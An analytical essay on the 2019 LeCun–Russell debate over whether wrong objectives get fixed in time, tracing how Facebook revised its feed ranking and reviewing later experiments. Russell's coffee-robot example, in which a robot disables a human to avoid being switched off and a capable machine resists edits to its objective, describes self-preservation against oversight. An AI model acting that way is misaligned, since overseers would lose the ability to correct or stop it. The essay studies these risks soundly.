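# LeCun's "Facebook changed its objective" argument: are misaligned objectives corrected in time?

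## What LeCun and Russell said about Facebook in 2019

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University, made the "Facebook changed its objective" argument in a public Facebook thread at the end of September 2019. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, had been warning that machines with wrongly specified goals become more dangerous as they become more capable. LeCun answered that people find such mistakes and fix them, and he gave the example of his own employer, Facebook, which had twice replaced the objective its news feed maximised. Russell thought the example proved his own case.

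### Objectives and proxies

An objective is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to make as large as possible. Suppose the engineers of Facebook's feed, the list of posts a user scrolls through, choose clicks as the objective. The software estimates the probability that the user will click on each post it could show, and puts the posts with the highest probabilities at the top. The objective is the sum of these probabilities over the posts the user sees, which is the expected number of clicks. A post's accuracy, or whether the user was glad to have opened it, affects the ranking only by changing those probabilities.

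Clicks bring in revenue, but they also serve as a sign that people find the posts worth reading. A click is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something valued but hard to measure, here the users' benefit. A headline that promises a secret and then withholds it gets the click but wastes the reader's time, so the proxy rises while the benefit falls. Surge AI's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* (2022), by a former employee of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, gives examples from all three companies. At Facebook, optimising for engagement (whatever users do on a platform that it can count, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent) led to low-quality clickbait. It also made Hooters the top search result for people looking for restaurants in Houston. At YouTube, optimising for watch time led to videos that were long for the sake of length. The target numbers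 kept rising throughout. This is one insider's recollection and comes without data, but it shows how these problems arise even when all the software works as designed.

An objective is misaligned if pursuing it damages things that its designers or the public care about. Neither LeCun nor Russell denied that Facebook once had such an objective.

### How the thread reached Facebook

The debate began when LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019). They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so AI systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Other researchers replied in the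 comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a lightly edited transcript of the discussion, and Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* has the same wording for the passages about Facebook.

Russell replied that a machine can be dangerous without a survival instinct. He described a toy decision problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, are useful for very different objectives.

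LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines would give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build an open-ended objective into such a machine without safeguard terms, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turned up. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong values "all the time". One of his examples was the maximising of clickthroughs in social media, which LeCun then took up.

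### LeCun's argument

He spread the argument over two consecutive comments. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good objectives are hard to design, and there will be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts.
2. What the situation calls for is a mechanism for changing objectives quickly when problems surface.
3. Facebook has done this. It stopped maximising clickthroughs "several years ago" and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion "about 2 years ago". It also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured content shared by friends over content that came directly from publishers.
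4. Machines are easier to correct than people. Education and law can shape a person's aims only from outside, whereas engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.
5. Therefore the risk of building an existential threat by accident is not high. Such threats, LeCun wrote, "have to be explicitly designed as such".

Russell could accept much of this. He had just written that there was "no hope" of working out the right values offline and then putting them into the machine, which states LeCun's opening premise more strongly than LeCun did. But the two drew different conclusions from it. LeCun wanted objectives that people can keep revising, with a part that handlers can train by interaction. This idea is related to his later proposals for AI with built-in guardrails. Russell wanted to stop building machines around a fixed objective altogether.

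The claim that platforms revise what they optimise also has some outside support. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* reports that Facebook added "well-being" metrics to its feed recommendations in 2017, and that YouTube began adding measures of user satisfaction and social responsibility around 2015. LeCun's "about 2 years ago" also refers to roughly 2017, shortly before Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour what it called Meaningful Social Interactions.

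LeCun's premises, that people can change an objective and that one company did, do not show that people will do so soon enough. His conclusion also depends on the correction premise, which is that people will notice a wrong objective in a deployed system and replace it before it does unacceptable harm. He did not state it in that form. He mostly implied it with the word "quickly" in his account of the mechanism, and he gave no figure for how long Facebook had ranked posts by clicks or by time spent before dropping either.

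### Russell's reply

Russell quoted LeCun's sentence about clickthroughs and time spent and wrote that it "makes my point for me", because Facebook stopped pursuing them when "it was the wrong objective function". Russell said LeCun had claimed that only the "extremely stupid" would give a super-powerful machine a wrong objective. He replied that Facebook's platform "is not super-smart but it is super-powerful", since billions of people spend hours a day on it, and "yet they put the wrong objective function into it".

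"Fortunately they were able to reset it", Russell added, but "one has to assume it's still optimizing a fixed objective". He said the platform also operates inside a large corporation designed to maximise another fixed objective, profit, which "means we cannot switch it off".

In this reply, Russell emphasises that competent people made the mistake in the first place. People often summarise the reply as "correction came only after harm", which is not his phrase. He does imply it, since a company resets an objective only after running it, and this one had been running on billions of people. But he doesn't say in the reply what the harm was or how long it lasted.

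Russell is plainly right about that fact, and it weakens LeCun's rhetoric about stupidity. LeCun had compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they had left something out. But Russell's "QED" proves less than it seems to, because he slightly changed the claim he was quoting. LeCun had called it "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and his next point allowed for bad behaviour that nobody had foreseen. That point would lead us to expect cases like Facebook's, where the owners later replaced a wrong objective. So the example refutes the idea that sensible people will get objectives right the first time, but it neither confirms nor refutes the correction premise.

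Russell's remark about a fixed objective was an inference, as his phrase "one has to assume" shows, and he offered no inside knowledge of the new ranking system. LeCun could accept the remark without weakening his argument much, because he was more or less recommending a series of fixed objectives, with people editing each one to produce the next. It counts against him only if each new objective brings a new fault, or if some later system makes the next edit impossible. Russell worried about both. His alternative, which he explained in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to accept being switched off, because the attempt to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake.

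In "We cannot switch it off", "we" means the public. Facebook's engineers could turn off the feed's software whenever they liked, and nothing in the example resembles a robot disabling a human. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview puts the point more plainly, saying that a company might leave a socially harmful recommender running because it makes money. This seems the most telling part of the reply, because it bears on LeCun's premise that machines are easy to edit. The software may be easy to edit while the organisation that controls it is not easy to change, and LeCun himself put corporations among the entities whose objectives society can shape only through law. He also conceded in the thread that fixing the values of corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI.

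Russell also compared the side effects of a wrong objective to externalities, the economists' term for damage that a firm doesn't count. He noted that governments can tax air pollution because it is relatively easy to measure, whereas manipulation of what people want and believe is very hard to measure. That makes correction harder to start.

Russell made a bolder claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that click-maximising algorithms learn to change users' preferences to make their clicks more predictable, and that this pushes people towards political extremes. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and doubts that this was already happening. The questioner reasoned that changing a person is hard, and that any gain in predictability would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people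 what they already like to click. The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't undermine the reply to LeCun, because a feed full of clickbait is enough to make the objective wrong, whether or not the software has altered anyone's politics.

### How the thread ended

LeCun did not accept that he had made Russell's case for him. In business and government, he wrote, people shape behaviour through incentives, contracts and laws, all of them proxies for what they really want, and they have to be able to modify these when loopholes and bad effects appear. "The Facebook story is unremarkable in that respect." When bad side effects emerge, somebody takes measures to correct them, often by removing the economic incentive, as with clickbait. He then proposed four points on which he and Russell might agree, numbering them from zero:

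0. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
1. Objective functions must therefore be updatable.
2. People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
3. There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as one educates a child, without reprogramming.

LeCun thought the remaining dispute was about the risk of inadvertently producing a system with a badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective, powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. The "somehow" shows how unlikely he found this. Russell had used the coffee robot to explain how it could happen, arguing that a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent people from changing its objective. LeCun had earlier objected that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, and that engineers trained the systems in advance,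 after which the systems carried out their task without regard to the objective.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, in effect moderated the discussion and wrote the last comment in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* transcript. He agreed with LeCun about how societies correct their laws and objectives, but questioned whether they would continue to have enough time to do so. He was concerned about the gradual increase in the power of some agents, at that time mostly large companies and some governments, and perhaps AI systems later. While the agents were only "weak humans", the harm from a bad law or a misaligned objective stayed limited and local. As agents grow more capable, they find it easier to exploit the gap between a rule and its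 purpose, and each mistake does more harm, until it may threaten the whole of society. That, he wrote, "does not leave much time and warning to react".

In March 2021 LeCun defended Facebook's handling of hateful disinformation against the Rohingya in Myanmar, in posts that The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021) collected. He wrote that the company had acted quickly once the problem became clear, though "certainly not quickly enough to prevent some bad things". This admission of delay concerned moderation, not the feed's objective. On 2 June 2024 he repeated the Facebook claim on X, in answer to a user who accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of inflaming and misinforming people to drive engagement. According to Benzinga (2024), he replied that the side effects of "simple engagement maximization", such as filter bubbles and sensational headlines,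 had come to light years earlier and that the company had since dealt with them. His example was a complete overhaul of the feed in 2017. This goes further than his 2019 argument, which used the feed as an example of a mistake that people could correct. He was now saying that the correction had worked and that the critics were relying on out-of-date information.

"Measures are taken to correct them" runs together several things that can succeed or fail separately, and the record of Facebook's feed bears on each:

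- Did Facebook notice the fault, and how long did that take?
- Once staff knew of it, did the people with authority over the feed act, including when acting would cost the company engagement?
- Was the new objective better than the old one, or did it bring faults of its own?
- Did the improvement last, given that the company could edit the objective back as easily as it had edited it the first time?
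- Does any of this carry over to more capable systems, where a mistake may cost more and the machine itself may have a reason to resist the edit?

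## How Facebook noticed and changed a harmful ranking rule

### Clickbait and time spent

In August 2014, Facebook changed its feed ranking to demote clickbait. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in the company's *News Feed FYI* that these posts had ranked high because they got many clicks. But in a survey, users preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article 80% of the time. Facebook therefore began to rank links partly by whether people who clicked spent time reading or came straight back, and whether they also liked, discussed or shared the post. A link with many clicks, quick returns and little discussion would now rank lower.

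Facebook found this fault by asking people what they wanted as well as measuring what they did. El-Arini and Tang did not announce that clicks would no longer affect ranking. Their post supports LeCun's remark in the 2019 thread about limiting clickbait, but it does not fully support his remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs.

His claim about time spent needs a similar qualification. On 31 January 2018 Facebook (2018) told investors that it had started showing fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017, and that its changes had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said on the earnings call that helping people connect was more important than maximising their time, as Business Recorder reported. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, was more cautious. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN Business,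 2021) reports that he told CNN Facebook was "slightly overvaluing" time spent and called the change a "rebalancing". Time spent probably still counted in the ranking, but with less weight. Still, Facebook knowingly gave up a lot of the user time it had been maximising, and LeCun was right that a company can do this.

### Meaningful Social Interactions

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced the replacement, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), a measure that gives points to comments, reactions and reshares. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. He told users he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement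 to fall.

Most of what outsiders know about these events inside Facebook comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company in 2021 and gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. Two newspaper articles drew on them that year: *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz), in the Wall Street Journal in September, and *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus), in the Washington Post in October. The collection has limits as evidence. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) reports that one employee, who had worked on civic integrity, gathered the roughly 1,300 documents. Gizmodo later published many of them but withheld two parts of Facebook's series of notes on MSI, according to *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron,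 Wodinsky and DeGeurin). A memo is good evidence of what an employee believed on a certain date but weaker evidence of what executives thought, and any reply that nobody copied is missing. The weights and dates are more reliable, because several newsrooms read the same papers and largely agree on them.

Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in these papers. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that they "never really figured out why metrics declined", but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause. An employee in a training video gave both reasons for acting: an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are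 compatible, but they made MSI both Facebook's proxy for users' well-being and a count of the engagement it wanted back.

In the launch version, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Metz reports that Facebook internally defined a significant comment as one with at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Shorter comments earned 15, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*.

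Consider two posts:

- 100 likes score 100 × 1 = 100.
- 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long comments score 10 + 50 + 150 = 210.

The second post scores higher with a quarter of the activity. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the people were, 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If all the activity on the second post came from strangers, its score would drop to 63. The multipliers lowered the score of a pile-on by strangers, but they did not distinguish a quarrel between friends from a friendly conversation.

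These totals count what people have already done, but the software ordered each feed by forecasting what the user would do, as it had with clicks. In simplified form, it multiplied the probability of each response by that response's weight, then added up the results along with many other signals. The sum is the post's ranking score, which determines how high it appears for that user. A 2% chance of a long comment adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, as much as a 60% chance of a like. A post that provokes a few people to write can therefore outrank one that most people would enjoy.

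Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also predicted how many more posts people would write, using experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the internal note contained no mention of questions about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a significant amount of research and run three tests on users before the launch. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", since the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

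### What staff found after the launch

MSI did some of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But Metz, using a research note from November 2019, reports that time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018. The two time figures may measure different things, because Facebook is more than its feed, but neither article explains the difference.

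Early signs of trouble came in the summer of 2018, when many users said in surveys that their feeds had become worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones that spread. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen. But a Facebook researcher looked into it in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. A check of 13 other publishers and domains showed the same pattern. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this.

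Political parties reacted to the same incentive. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on their conversations with parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to hold back, but "you use what works".

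The Polish figure is an unnamed party's estimate of its own conduct, and the party had a reason to blame Facebook. A Washington Post report from Warsaw, reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the complaints with public data. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, found that negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned negative in 2015, after it lost elections and well before MSI. The main page of Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, so he would have missed attacks elsewhere. His data support the claim that Facebook rewarded negativity more after 2018, but give less support to the claim that parties in general changed as much as one of them said.

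Researchers outside the company had trouble establishing what the ranking change did. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that local Republican parties' posts got twice as many shares as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The timing fits a change in ranking, but Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022) reported that Reuning acknowledged nobody could establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

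Facebook reacted faster when a fault reduced its number of users. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a different mix with more video, an early step in the later turn to recommended video. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), Krishna Gade, who managed the feed's engineers from 2016 to 2018, said that the engineers got a notification every few days when likes or comments were down. Outrage increased likes and comments, so it did not trigger these notifications.

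### The angry reaction

The best-documented repair changed a single ranking weight. In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The dates below come mainly from Merrill and Oremus, with details from CBS News and Metz.

| Date | Weight of an angry reaction (like = 1) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Facebook gives all five reactions the same weight. An employee warns that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. A colleague replies, "It's possible." |
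| 2018 | 4 | Facebook lowers all five reactions together. |
| April 2019 | 4 | Facebook starts demoting posts that attract a disproportionate number of angry reactions. How widely it did so is unclear. |
| July 2019 | 4 | Staff circulate a proposal to count several reactions no more than a like, or not at all. |
| November 2019 | 4 | A researcher reports that angry reactions are "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation. |
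| Late 2019 | 4 | Facebook drops a plan to extend the new weights worldwide at the last minute. |
| January 2020 | 1.5 | Facebook lowers all the reactions again. |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stops counting angry reactions and sets love and sad at 2. |

The correction lag, the time from putting a faulty objective into use to removing the fault, was about three years in this case. Facebook took roughly two years to notice the fault, from the choice of the weight in 2017 to the evidence that staff had by mid-2019. It then took another 14 months to decide, from the July 2019 proposal to September 2020.

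It seems too harsh to count the 2017 warning as the moment Facebook noticed the problem, because the employee was guessing and colleagues couldn't yet know the answer. Counting it would mean that Facebook spent almost the whole delay deciding what to do. But data scientists eventually tested the guess by comparing reactions on harmful posts with reactions on other posts, a simple comparison that Facebook could probably have made in 2018.

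Staff seem to have delayed the decision because they disagreed about whether Facebook should rank emotions at all, not because of profit, at least in the documents that journalists have described. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make people angry. An employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out" when Facebook decided to keep treating all the reactions alike. The company finally acted because further research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Public relations was also a factor. According to Metz, staff asked the communications department in July 2020 whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

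After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one document, users were just as active as before. The news reports don't give the size of the drop, and it may not be due entirely to the new weight, because Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes. The steady activity is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, against 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. Even at 5 points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2.1 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes alone. The rule could therefore strongly promote the few posts that attracted anger while having very little effect on Facebook's total engagement.

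Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Washington Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", for implying that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when love and the other reactions also got 5 points. It also complained that the Post left Facebook's corrections until late in the article. The criticism of the headline is fair, and it matters here because a careless uniform weight is a better example of a wrong objective than a deliberate plan to spread rage. But Techdirt wrongly says that Facebook lowered only the angry reaction's weight in 2018, which makes the company look quicker to find the specific problem than it was.

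### Demotions and the fixes Zuckerberg limited

While the weights stayed in place, Facebook relied on demotions. If its software judged that a post was probably harmful, it could cut the post's ranking score, for example by half. This works when scores are close together. The average post scored a few hundred, so a harmful post with 400 points would fall to 200 and most users would never scroll down to it. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Half a billion points was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Demotion therefore failed on the posts that the rest of the formula scored highest, and one employee wrote that "civic demotions not working" was a "scary thought".

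The integrity team, which worked to find and reduce the platform's harmful effects, also wanted to change how the feed treated reshares. Researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Later the team focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score for a user if the software predicted that other people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post partly because it was likely to start arguments among those people.

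In early tests, weakening downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing the idea when they met, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook announced an expansion of similar tests for political content in August 2021.

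Zuckerberg's condition is understandable if MSI measures something good, since a fix that destroyed a lot of good conversation would be a poor one. But the team was arguing that MSI had been counting the wrong things. Some of the points that a fix would remove came from spreading false posts, so a drop in MSI could mean that the fix was working. Under Zuckerberg's condition, fixes to MSI were judged by their effect on MSI itself. Removing the angry reaction's points passed such a test easily because there were so few of them. Reshares and comments made up much more of the activity that Facebook had adopted MSI to increase.

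Hao describes a similar rule for ranking changes in general, under which engineers tested each new model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement fell too much. A former researcher told her that his team had proposed to stop maximising engagement alone for users who showed signs of depression, and that managers resisted such proposals. Facebook said it could find no record of that proposal.

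The company rejected the wider accusation. Clegg (2021), its head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to Facebook's leaders. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed some of them growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a good answer to anyone who blames MSI for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that the formula rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this. He told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity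 team to find such problems and reduce them "as efficiently as possible". LeCun had made much the same argument two years earlier.

### What was public when LeCun and Russell argued

The 2019 thread took place during these events. At the end of September, an angry reaction still counted as much as four likes. Facebook's researchers had been writing about outrage for almost a year, and the proposal to change the reaction weights was two months old. The weights, the research and the proposal were not public. In 2017 Facebook had told Mashable only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Outsiders did have some hints. Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a report published in 2019 that found angry reactions dominating many pages after the switch to MSI.

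There is no reason to think LeCun knew of them either. He had been hired to lead Facebook's fundamental research lab, which Hao distinguishes from the team that built machine learning into the company's products. LeCun and Russell were discussing faults that Facebook had already announced and dealt with, while its staff were still arguing about what to do with the replacement.

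## Whether the new objectives were better and whether they lasted

A change of objective is a correction only if the new objective does less damage than the old one. Researchers can test this by giving some people a different ranking while others keep the usual one. The main experiments of this kind came too late to compare Facebook's feed before and after MSI, but they give some idea of how much a feed ranked by engagement harms its readers and whether another ranking would harm them less.

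### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from late September to late December. A control group kept the normal ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). A chronological feed doesn't maximise anything, so the experiment tested what happens when a platform drops its objective.

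People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Users of the chronological feed were not significantly less hostile to the other party or less divided on issues than the control group, and they were no more or less likely to vote.

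A companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. This is close to what Facebook's integrity team had wanted, though more drastic. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news afterwards, though this may not hold for Facebook users in general. Removing reshares had no significant effect on polarisation. The participants were heavy users. By Iyer's account, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more, so removing reshares reduced these people's time on Facebook by about 5% (1.64 / 1.73 ≈ 0.95).

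Other experiments from the same election had similar results. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reduced content from repeat publishers of misinformation by about 70% and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

These null results are good evidence against the claim that an engagement-ranked feed makes its readers much more hostile or extreme within a few months, and against the bolder claim in Russell's *Human Compatible*, at least over that period. They are weaker evidence against the complaints in Facebook's internal documents, which were largely about what the ranking led parties and publishers to write. The experiments changed only what the participants saw, so parties and publishers were still writing for the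 old ranking.

The control group's feed was also better than usual. Facebook had stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, the month the chronological experiment began. Around the election, it also made 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") changes to limit falsehoods about voting. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that gap. The two percentages can't be subtracted from each other because they use different definitions of "untrustworthy".

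UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raises the same objection to the misinformation experiment and adds that the experiment counted only sources Meta had already caught. Unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers flagged.

Michael Wagner, the academic who monitored the partnership's independence, thought the work was rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda". That seems fair, because the results are credible but answer a narrower question than Facebook's critics were asking.

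### Alternatives to engagement

A feed that doesn't change people's politics can still show them things they would rather not see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

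The tweets chosen for engagement were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies, and researchers generally call a difference of 0.2 small.) Authors also expressed much more anger in the political tweets chosen for engagement, by 0.75. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. So engagement was a passable proxy for what users said they wanted, except for political tweets, where it was a bad one.

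Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new objective fixed one fault but might have introduced another, by showing people more of what they already believed. Another version largely avoided this by breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them already selected for engagement, so a real platform might do better or worse. But it is a small working example of the repeated revision LeCun recommended.

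Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile content directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published under a new title in 2025. The experiment ran for ten days on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds.

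Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Their final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

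This does not necessarily contradict the null results from 2020. Most posts on Facebook are not about politics, and removing reshares or like-minded sources changes a feed in many ways at once. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, for people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

In a longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that reduction, the gap between how warmly people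 felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, while time on X rose by 0.32.

The average effect is tiny, and it was on one of ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to test. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

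Overall, the harm that researchers can measure in individual readers looks small, and so do the improvement from a better ranking and the loss of engagement that comes with it. The small loss of engagement helps LeCun's case in one respect, because it suggests that a company could improve its objective without giving up much, but it also makes it harder to excuse a company that doesn't try.

### What the 2017 and 2018 changes did to news sites

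Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, come closer to evaluating the changes LeCun had in mind. They studied two of them. In December 2017, Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that beg for likes, votes or shares, and at the end of January 2018 it promoted friends' posts as part of the move to MSI. Using data on 136 news sites from August 2017 to March 2018, they compared visits from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking.

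After Facebook demoted engagement bait, visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, although the estimate is only marginally significant. The sites that lost visits were the most recently founded ones, which may have relied more on engagement bait. Sites that were good at search engine optimisation seemed to recover within a month. They may have switched to better content or found a new way to game the ranking. Chiou and Tucker also found that people logged off Facebook less often, which they took as a sign of a better experience. This finding rests on only 12 monthly observations.

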